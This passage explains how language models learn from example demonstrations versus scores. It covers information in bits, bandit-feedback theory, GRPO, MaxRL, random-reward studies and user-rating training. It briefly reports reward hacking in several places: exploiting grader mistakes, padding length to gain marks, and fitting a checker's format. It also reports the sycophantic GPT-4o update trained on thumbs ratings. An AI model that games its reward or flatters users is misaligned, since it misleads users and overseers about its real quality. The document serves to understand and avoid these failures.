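The curve may have flattened because π0.5 was trained too little on each demonstration in the larger subsets. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every subset, so the model went through the set of 12 demonstrations about 31 times but the set of 200 only about twice. He plans to repeat the experiment with the number of passes held constant.

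Useful examples can also appear to have no effect because of how the model is fine-tuned. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The robot succeeded in 4 of 110 trials, and adding demonstrations did not help. When he trained all the weights in the part of the model that produces movements, the robot succeeded in 130 of 200. He had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods, but O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA in language models was about 33 times the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning. In a single pilot, Cowling raised the LoRA rate tenfold, and successes went from 0 to 5 out of 10. Another learning rate is therefore worth trying before concluding that 50 examples have no effect.

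Small tests can also mislead. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten ball positions, the two results differed by two successes on average. He estimates that two models tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The whole procedure would take the philosophy expert a long time, because she has no examples yet and would have to write 100 essays or find them elsewhere. At a day per essay, writing even the first 50 would take ten working weeks. It would make sense to start with 12, 25 and 50, and to go on to 100 only if the curve is still rising or she has reason to think the skill is new to the model. She should shuffle the essays before dividing them, because her later ones may be better than her first.

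The test set takes less work to build, because it needs only prompts. She could set aside 25 questions that appear in none of the examples and have the original model and each fine-tuned model answer them. With subsets of 12, 25, 50 and 100, that makes 125 essays to mark, about twice as many as she has marked so far. She should mark them in mixed order without knowing which model wrote which. Cowling knew which model was running when he scored his trials, and had to correct 27 of 1,340 results after checking the recordings, a check she can't make with essays.

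Before anyone writes an example, she can also estimate the smallest gain she could detect. If marks for a model's essays have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 marks has a standard error of 2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.8. A gain of less than about 5 or 6 points could be chance. Comparing the models question by question should let her detect somewhat smaller gains, since a hard question tends to lower every model's mark. The figure of 10 is only a guess, but she can replace it with the standard deviation of her 60 marks.

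## How much a score tells the model

The philosophy expert would need about ten weeks to write 50 examples, and she already has 60 scores. To compare how much the model can learn from the examples and from the scores, she can measure both in bits, the unit used in information theory. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. In general, learning an outcome that had probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes give more information. An outcome with probability 1/8 gives three bits, as much as the results of three fair coin tosses.

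The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the same quantity in different units. Dividing the loss of 4.6 on "Promises can lapse" by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives 6.6 bits.

### Seeing the answer or hearing "wrong"

Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and a student thinks 1,000 words are equally likely. If the teacher tells him the right word, he learns log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If he has to guess and the teacher says only "right" or "wrong", he will hear "wrong" 999 times in 1,000. That rules out a single word and gives him 0.0014 bits. Once in 1,000 times he hears "right" and gets the full 10 bits. His average gain is

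H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that his guess is right. At p = 1/1,000 the average is about 0.011 bits, nearly 900 times less than he would get from seeing the answer. The same sums apply to a language model, with its pass rate as p.

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
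| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A verdict gives the most information when the pass rate is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. A model whose pass rate rises from 1/1,000 to 1/100 succeeds ten times as often, but still gets less than a tenth of a bit from each verdict on average.

A verdict can't give the student more information than the answer itself, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The last row seems to show otherwise because its 0.15 bits is what he learns from the answer when it is the word he expected, while its 0.47 bits is the verdict's average, which includes the times he was wrong. One time in ten the answer is some other word, and seeing it gives him at least 3.3 bits.

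### The 60 marks in bits

A mark out of 100 can carry more than a verdict. If all 101 possible marks were equally likely and perfectly accurate, each would carry 6.7 bits. Real marks contain noise. Suppose the true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 15 points and the expert's marking error has one of 5, about the same as the automatic grader in Ye and Benton's story experiment. If both follow a bell curve, one mark carries

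½ log₂(1 + 15²/5²) = ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.7 bits

which is enough to sort essays into about three grades. If the essays and the marking errors are independent of each other, all 60 marks carry about 100 bits. A computer needs about that much to store the word "philosophers".

At 1.5 bits per token, a 1,500-token example essay carries about 2,250 bits. By this count, it holds more than 20 times as much information as all 60 marks together.

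These figures depend on guesses. If the standard deviation of her marks is only 10 points, with the same marking error, each mark carries one bit and the whole set carries 60. The number of bits per token is also uncertain. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives around 1 bit as the usual figure for language-model datasets. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An example essay could therefore carry from 1,500 to 4,500 bits.

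Marks and examples also carry different kinds of information. The 100 bits describe how good 60 existing essays are, and the model would still have to work out why. Suppose the marks depended on ten yes/no features out of 1,000 candidates. Identifying the right ten takes about 78 bits, so even a perfect learner would have only about 22 bits left to learn how much each feature matters. The 2,250 bits cover every choice the writer made, including "ashes" instead of "remains". Thinking Machines also note that, for datasets in general, the bit count measures the information a model needs to memorise the text, which is more than it needs to learn anything useful from it.

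Counting the expert's time narrows the gap between a mark and an example. If a mark takes her ten minutes, she can give 48 in an eight-hour day, worth about 80 bits in total. If writing one example takes the whole day, it yields about 28 times as many bits. Writing the example is then the better use of her day if more than about one in 28 of its bits concerns what makes the essay good, assuming that every bit in a mark does. How to measure that share is an open problem.

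### One number for a long attempt

Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole attempt one number, so Thinking Machines argue that an attempt supplies O(1) bits regardless of its length, while the information in an example grows with every token. They trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied 320,000 bits. They used this to explain why LoRA works so well for reinforcement learning. Even LoRA's smallest setting trains about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-weight model, which is more than enough to store 320,000 bits. That setting performed as well as training all the weights.

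The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which make each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Each update multiplies the advantage by a direction, which is the change to the model's weights that would make that attempt more likely. The direction can have billions of components, but all of them follow from the weights and the text the model has just written. Only the advantage depends on the scorer's criteria. If it can take B distinguishable values, an update carries at most log₂ B bits about those criteria, and none if every attempt gets the same score. Thinking Machines add that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract much more information, for example by training a model to predict what it will observe.

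Even 320,000 bits may be too high. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that when a problem has one right answer, 32 verdicts can reveal only which of the model's answers is right, or that none is. That makes at most 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits per problem and 50,000 bits for 10,000 problems. The post also shows why a correct solution is worth more when an expert supplies it. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the expert's solution carries 10 bits. Finding a correct solution among the model's own attempts takes about 1,000 attempts, so the gain per attempt is back to about 0.01 bits.

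Scoring every step separately raises the limit in proportion to the number of steps. If the expert marked ten paragraphs separately, she could supply up to ten times as much information per essay. She would probably supply less, because paragraphs in the same essay tend to be good or bad together.

Ord compares information with the computing power needed to produce it. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single verdict, and an agent on a long software task might write a million. He concludes that pretraining provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of computing as this kind of training. The gap is smaller for the essays, which provide about one bit per 900 tokens. The expert's reading time is also scarcer than computing power, since a model can write thousands of essays overnight, more than she can read.

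Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than that from either pretraining or reinforcement learning. Some of what it learns in pretraining is of almost no use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it produces great depth in a narrow task, while the much larger amount of information in pretraining produces breadth. If he is right, a model trained on scores for essays about promises might improve at writing those essays and at little else.

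### The price of verdicts in theory

Learning theorists call right-or-wrong feedback "bandit feedback", after slot machines, whose players find out only what the lever they pulled pays. In the standard problem, a learner sees a question, picks one of k possible labels, and finds out whether it was correct. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares this learner's mistakes with those of a learner who always sees the right label. When some rule under consideration is always correct, the learner with bandit feedback makes at most 8k log k times as many mistakes, and in some problems at least (k − 1)/2 times as many. With ten labels, the worst case is therefore between 4.5 and 184 times as many. When no rule is perfect, the ratio is roughly the square root of k, counting only mistakes beyond those of the best rule.

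The simplest strategy is to guess at random among the k possible labels, which finds the right one on average once in k tries. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a better one. The learner uses its correct guesses to learn a rule that halves the list of plausible labels for each question, then guesses only from the shorter list, and repeats until one label is left. The paper proves that for nearly all problems this is close to the best any learner can do. The number of attempts grows with the total number of wrong alternatives, across the different questions, that the learner has to eliminate one at a time.

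Some questions eliminate many alternatives at once. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a patient with an unknown bacterial infection. If a drug works against half of the candidate species, its success or failure rules out half of them. Ten such tests are enough for 1,000 candidates, while testing them one by one takes about 500 tries on average.

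Marks on essays have to work more like the drug example. There are so many possible essays that marks would be useless if a low one counted only against the essay that received it. But a low mark for an essay with a vague opening is also some evidence against other essays with vague openings. How much a mark rules out depends on whether the learner groups essays by the features the expert cares about. Pretraining helps with this, though the theorems don't measure how much.

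Essays also differ from the standard problem because many different essays can be good, and a model can then learn less from examples than from verdicts. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove this in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, using a problem that can be restated in terms of essays. Suppose an essay can open with its conclusion, an example or an objection. One kind of marker always accepts the conclusion and also accepts either the example or the objection, with no pattern across questions in which of the two it accepts. Another kind always accepts both the example and the objection but never the conclusion.

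The model can't learn which kind of marker is reading from example essays that never open with the conclusion, however many it sees. A single verdict on an essay that does open with its conclusion is enough to identify the marker. The model can then always open with the conclusion for the first kind of marker, or always open with an example for the other.

The number of examples needed can also grow much faster than the number of verdicts as the target error rate falls. In some problems with up to three acceptable answers per question, halving the error rate can take eight times as many examples but only about twice as many verdicts. The researchers built these worst cases for the proof. Still, an expert's own essays may well leave out things she would accept from someone else, and only her marks could show that.

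### Few bits about the right thing

The weakest part of the case against scores is that it treats all bits of information as equally useful. When a model imitates an essay, most of what it learns is about wording that has little to do with quality. A score contains much less information, but apart from grading errors, all of it is about quality.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict that reinforcement learning should need a much smaller change to the model than supervised fine-tuning does. It argues that supervised fine-tuning gives the model no way to tell which features of an example matter, so the model has to store them all. In reinforcement learning, by its account, features that affect the score repeatedly occur with high scores, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many fresh attempts.

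TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA built to test this, can have as few as one trainable number. It adds a mixture of fixed patterns to the original weights. Training adjusts only how much of each pattern to add, and many layers can share the same trainable numbers. With 13 of these numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes up 26 bytes.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion weights, and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when its final answer matched the correct one, while supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate solutions. The researchers tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best, averaging over three runs.

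| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best when it trained at least a million numbers. On harder mathematics, reinforcement learning that trained 196 numbers achieved 87% of the average improvement from training every weight. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

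Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Their results for harder mathematics list the untrained model's score on these same word problems as 88%, a number they took from earlier work, instead of 76%. If a different prompt or answer format explains the gap, much of the improvement to 91% may have come from presenting answers in the way the checker expected.

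The comparison also put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, because its solutions came from outside, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to this difference. In its experiments, a model learned to imitate its own correct, reasonably short solutions. Its answers became shorter and stayed accurate when new solutions kept coming from the latest version of the model, but accuracy fell substantially when the same kind of solutions were collected in advance.

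Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested how far this explanation goes. He gave both methods the same counting problems and the same checker, and in two of three comparisons each method sampled 19,200 attempts. One model learned from all its attempts by reinforcement learning, and another imitated only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning scored 8 to 11 points higher. Collecting fresh attempts for the imitating model in three rounds closed about 30% of the gap in the comparison where he tried it. So where the attempts come from matters, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Reinforcement learning also drew fresh attempts far more often and learned from failures, which the imitating model never saw.

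The model wrote the text itself, so only the checker's verdicts contained anything new about the task. This is why the imitating model did not win, even though the text contained more bits than the verdicts.

### Small updates and many scores

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make 208 bits, only about twice what the 60 marks carry. But Morris and colleagues used far more than 60 marks to find their update. They went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, which comes to 90,000 scored attempts in a single run. Their experiment shows that an update this small can be sufficient, but not that 60 or even 120 marks would be enough to find one.

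A four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits, so someone who knows it can pass it on in a moment. Guessing it takes about 5,000 tries on average if the only feedback is whether each guess is right.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the number of scores. It compares models token by token before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model ranked a different token first at only 1% to 4% of positions, and that token was nearly always among the original model's top five. At most of these positions, the original model had been uncertain about the next token. When the researchers replaced the original model's choices only at these positions, it matched the trained model's accuracy.

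They then built a method that trains only at these uncertain points, raising the probability of tokens that led to right answers and lowering that of tokens that led to wrong ones. With tens of problems and a few hundred attempts, it matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning. A few hundred scores is not far from 60, but their checker made almost no marking errors, and they used only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, with several attempts at each. The philosophy expert has noisy marks and one essay per question, so she can't compare a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

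### What the model can nearly do

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because they are talking about models with different amounts left to learn. If the model already writes good essays now and then, a few bits of well-targeted information can make it do so more often. If it never writes one, all its scores are for essays that fall short, and they don't tell it what is missing.

The experiments are mostly consistent with this. In Chaudhry's tests, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but did not enable them to solve more problems. The average success rate of a single attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But the original model could already solve 98% of the test problems at least once in 64 tries, and the trained models solved slightly fewer.

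In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model to diagnose failures in the training of AI models, a task it initially did badly. The original model scored 0.311 on the hard problems. Training on 1,200 examples raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the original model raised it only to 0.314, though a longer run might have raised it further. They also ran 60 steps to see what reinforcement learning could add to the examples, and found no detectable gain on problems of the same kind. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so the model had few differences in score to learn from.

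The limit is less strict when scores are plentiful. Each round of training changes the model's attempts, so the model can learn in stages a behaviour it could not produce at first. Ord mentions DeepMind's Go and Atari programs, which became far better than people through reinforcement learning. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it is an open question when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

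Sixty marks are too few to train the model in stages. Suppose the expert most wants the essays to raise a serious objection to their own argument. If the model does this in a tenth of its essays, about six of the 60 should have such an objection, and her marks could help make them more common. If it does so once in 1,000 essays, there is only a 6% chance that any of the 60 has one. If none does, her marks would give the model no information about serious objections, however carefully she gave them.

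60 marks are enough to test only a few features, even common ones. Suppose half of the essays discuss a concrete case. With marks as spread out as in the calculation above, the difference between the two halves' average marks has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of more than 8 points would probably not be chance. But if she or a training program checked 1,000 irrelevant features, about 50 would show gaps that large by chance.

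## Training directly on scores

Reinforcement learning can train a model on scores, without any examples to copy. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. The program then repeats the cycle with the updated model, often thousands of times.

### One group of four essays

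Suppose the model writes four essays on the promise to the dying friend, and the philosophy expert scores them 40, 55, 60 and 85. The average is 60, so each essay's advantage is its score minus 60.

| Mark | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation | Second word of the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −1.23 | are |
| 55 | −5 | −0.31 | matter |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | are |
| 85 | +25 | +1.54 | can |

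The program treats each essay like an example in supervised fine-tuning, except that it multiplies the essay's loss by its advantage. The weights change in proportion to

Σ (score − average score) × ∇ log p(attempt | prompt)

where ∇ log p is the change to the weights that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest. The model moves towards the essay marked 85 and away from the one marked 40. It ignores the one marked 60.

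Suppose all four essays begin with "Promises", and the model gives the next word the same probabilities as before: 0.40 for "are", 0.30 for "matter", 0.20 for "can" and 0.10 for "bind". Because the advantages add up to zero, each word's logit changes in proportion to the total advantage of the essays that used it. That total is −20 for "are", −5 for "matter", +25 for "can" and 0 for "bind". With a step of 0.02 per point of advantage, "can" rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and "are" falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The expert may have given the 85 for an objection in the sixth paragraph, but every token in that essay, including "can", gets the same advantage. Separating the objection's effect on the score from that of the word "can" requires many more groups.

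Without the subtraction, all four marks would be positive, and the program would push the model towards even the essay marked 40. Subtracting a constant from every mark makes individual updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because training a model on its own essays with equal weights changes nothing on average. Using the average mark for the same prompt also accounts for the question's difficulty, since a 60 may be a good mark on a hard question.

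A widely used version of this method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in the third column of the table. This can be a drawback when marks are noisy. If the four marks were 58, 60, 60 and 62, the best essay would get +1.41, almost as much as the essay marked 85 gets above, even though a 2-point lead is well within the expert's likely marking error.

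The expert's 60 records contain one essay per question, so each group has only one essay and its average is that essay's own mark. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the records.

### How pass/fail training relates to imitation

When scores are only pass or fail, reinforcement learning and supervised training are exactly related. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) expresses this relation in terms of the pass rate, the total probability of all outputs that would pass. The objective in reinforcement learning is to maximize the pass rate itself, while the objective in maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised training, is to maximize its logarithm.

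Suppose just two answers would pass, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, so the pass rate is 0.04. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, the gradient of the pass rate is

0.03 g₁ + 0.01 g₂ = 0.04 × (0.75 g₁ + 0.25 g₂)

Three quarters of the model's successes are the first answer and one quarter are the second, so the bracket is the average log-probability gradient over successes. In general,

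gradient of pass rate = pass rate × average of ∇ log p(attempt) over successes

gradient of log pass rate = average of ∇ log p(attempt) over successes

The second line is what supervised fine-tuning on the model's successful attempts would compute. Reinforcement learning multiplies this by the pass rate, so it learns slowly where success is rare. A question with a pass rate of 1/1,000 gets 1/500 of the weight of a question with a pass rate of 1/2.

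Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, removes the extra factor by dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. If 2 of 16 attempts pass, the three methods give these advantages:

| Method | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus average | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| GRPO (divide by standard deviation) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| MaxRL (divide by average) | +7 | −1 |

MaxRL can't fully make up for rare success, because a group of attempts with no successes still produces no update. With 16 attempts per question, it multiplies the weight of a question with a pass rate of 1/1,000 by about 16, while exact maximum likelihood would multiply it by 1,000. More attempts bring MaxRL closer to exact maximum likelihood.

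Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods on labelling photographs, a task where the correct labels are known, so supervised training is also possible. Plain reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve on its low initial pass rate, even with 1,024 attempts per photograph. With enough attempts, MaxRL performed nearly as well as supervised training, although it was also trained only on whether each attempt was right or wrong.

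MaxRL assumes pass/fail scores, so it doesn't apply directly to marks out of 100. *The Tail and the Judge* extends the idea to continuous scores by giving the most weight to levels of quality that the model rarely reaches. In the expert's case, an essay marked 85 would count for more if the model almost never wrote one that good. The tests covered tasks such as mazes and locating objects, where a program can measure quality exactly, so it is unclear how well this would work when a human marker makes errors. A rare high mark is also more likely than a typical one to be partly luck.

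### Millions of scored attempts

Each update in reinforcement learning uses essays written by the current model. The updated model writes slightly different essays, which nobody has marked, so training needs a grader throughout. In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, the user has to supply the grader before training starts, and the service applies it to several new responses per prompt.

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each, or 512 scored attempts. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the MaxRL experiments, Qwen3 models were trained on 256 prompts per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 1,000 steps, or about 4.1 million scored attempts per run.

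The expert's 60 marks would cover less than an eighth of one step of DeepSeek's run. She would need more than 400 years of full-time work to mark 5.3 million essays at ten minutes each.

DeepSeek could score so many attempts because a program compared final answers with the correct ones or ran code against test cases. Guo and colleagues say that reliable graders are hard to build for tasks such as writing. They used trained graders for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against such a grader can teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

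### One update from old marks

The expert could still make one update with the marks she has. She would subtract the average of all 60 marks from each mark, multiply each essay's loss by the result, and go through the essays once at a low learning rate. If the essays came from the same model with the same settings, the update would point in the right direction on average. But with only 60 essays, much of it would be due to chance, and some essays would be above or below the average only because their question was easy or hard.

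The improvement would probably be too small to notice. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, the average grade rose by about 0.02 points for every 60 graded attempts. Even if learning were a hundred times faster at the start, the gain would be about 2 points, which is less than the expert could detect by marking 25 essays from each model.

Further passes over the same essays would be less reliable, because the model would have changed since writing them. In principle, the program can correct for this by multiplying each essay's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 1,500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole essay becomes about 3 million times more likely, and a handful of essays can outweigh the rest. GRPO limits the problem by clipping, which stops an attempt from affecting the update once its probability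 has moved far enough in the intended direction. DeepSeek also kept its data fresh by having the model write 8,192 attempts at a time, splitting them into 16 batches, and using each batch once.

Low marks are also difficult to train on because the program can keep making a low-marked essay less likely indefinitely, whereas in supervised training the updates get smaller as the example's probability approaches 1. The low-marked essay also doesn't show what the model should write instead. After many passes, the model may avoid the wording of the weak essays without writing any better, or it may stop writing sensibly.

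### Training on a single prompt

The one-problem experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* seems to get around the shortage. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, nearly as high as the 75.2% it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

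The run used one prompt but many scores. Each step contained 128 copies of the problem with 8 attempts at each, so the program scored 1,024 attempts per step. The model reached its best result on MATH500 after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million scored attempts. Training on a different problem produced its best result, 64.0%, after only 20 steps, or about 20,000 scored attempts. A person had to provide only the problem's numerical answer, because a program could compare every attempt with it. An expert can't provide a number that would let a program score every new essay on promises in the same way.

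The sail problem was also one the model could nearly solve. In 128 attempts before training, it usually got everything right up to the last step, a cube root. Its most common answer was 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key.

Much of the improvement did not depend on a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer key to 929725, which the model had almost no chance of producing, accuracy still reached 64.4%. When they changed it to 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, accuracy reached only 57.0%, presumably because the program could then reward mistakes. Their training also included a term that encourages more varied predictions of the next token. This term alone, without any score, raised accuracy to 63.4%. Part of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

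Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated one-prompt training on a range of models and found that it worked well on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on others.

### Gains from random scores

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained no information about the answer. A coin toss decided whether each attempt was rewarded, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

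Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a useful habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without being able to run it. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with rewards that had nothing to do with correctness. They attribute this rise to GRPO's clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already likely. Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which lack this habit, often gained nothing from rewards unrelated to correctness.

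*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the test was flawed because the Qwen model had seen its problems in pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly made calculation problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers caused performance to collapse.

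*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, so memorised problems can't be the whole explanation. The paper compares two saved versions of the model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from soon after its developers had switched to more task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from what each version could already do or nearly do, since everything else was the same.

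Results varied greatly between runs. On attempts by the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but in its best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. Reporting only the best of several runs would be very misleading. The causes are still disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

The philosophy expert should therefore be careful about crediting her marks with any improvement. She can check by shuffling the 60 marks among the essays, training a second copy of the model on the shuffled marks, and comparing new essays from both models without knowing which model wrote which. If the two do equally well, the model learned nothing useful from the real marks. One run of each is too few if runs vary as much as Mao and colleagues found, but every extra run gives her more essays to mark. Chandak, Goel and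 Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should also at least beat a better prompt, which needs no training.

### Conditions for success

OpenAI's guide says that reinforcement fine-tuning can't help a model that never succeeds at the task. The chance that a group of attempts includes a success depends on the pass rate and the size of the group. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 81% at a pass rate of 1/10, 15% at 1/100 and 1.6% at 1/1,000. A model that always succeeds can't improve either, because all its scores are the same.

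An essay marked out of 100 rarely gets 0, so the scores in a group will nearly always differ, but the differences may not reflect what the expert most wants. Suppose the expert most wants a serious objection and none of the 16 essays has one. Training will still favour the essays with the highest marks, which may have scored higher because they have fewer clumsy sentences. The model will then learn to avoid clumsy sentences without getting better at raising objections.

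OpenAI's guide also warns against questions that a model can get right by guessing, and recommends replacing them with open-ended ones. A model that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Essay scoring has a similar weakness. If the expert tends to give a few extra points to longer essays, the model can raise its score just by writing more, and over thousands of updates it may learn to do little else.

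Experts should also agree on what a good answer is. OpenAI suggests checking whether experts who work independently, with the same information as the model, reach the same answers. The philosophy expert could ask a colleague to mark 15 of the essays she has marked, without showing him or her the marks she gave. If the two rank the essays very differently, training on more marks from either would teach the model that person's taste.

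She already has enough prompts to start, since OpenAI recommends between several dozen and a few hundred. But she has no grader that can score the model's new essays on those prompts as it writes them.

It also helps to start with a strong model. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of mathematics problems with known answers to improve a model with 1.7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on this small model brought it to 75.9% on a standard test. It reached 79.3% when they instead applied reinforcement learning to a model with 8 billion weights, using the same problems, and then trained the small model to match the large one's token probabilities. When they skipped reinforcement learning on the large model, the small one reached only 71.5%, so the advantage did not come from size alone. They tested only mathematics and code, but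 the same approach makes sense for essays. If the expert has access to a model that sometimes writes what she wants, she should use her marks to train that one.

### Signs of failure

The average score can rise while the model's range narrows. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model on the same set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. With GRPO and a similar method, single attempts were most accurate after about 10 passes, and as training continued the model became much less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. With MaxRL, single attempts improved more slowly but eventually became more accurate, and the model's range narrowed less. A simple test for essays is to have the model answer one question ten times. If all ten essays make the same argument in the same order, later rounds will have little to compare, and the advantages will mostly reflect marking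 noise.

The model can also get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning, because its rewards checked only the answer and the format. For the next model, Guo and colleagues added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. This may be less of a problem when an expert gives a single overall mark, because she would notice mixed languages and lower the mark. An automatic grader might miss it, so someone still has to read some of the essays during training.

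### Ratings from users

Companies with many users can collect far more scores than any expert could give, though each score contains little information. The code editor Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept or reject. The company releases new versions throughout the day so that the data come from a recent model. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, one round of releasing a model and collecting data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

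Cursor reports that the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer rejected suggestions. Rewards can teach a model to hold back suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. For example, if an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 point and making no suggestion earns 0, a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four.

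In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have caused the problem. It also said that the changes had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

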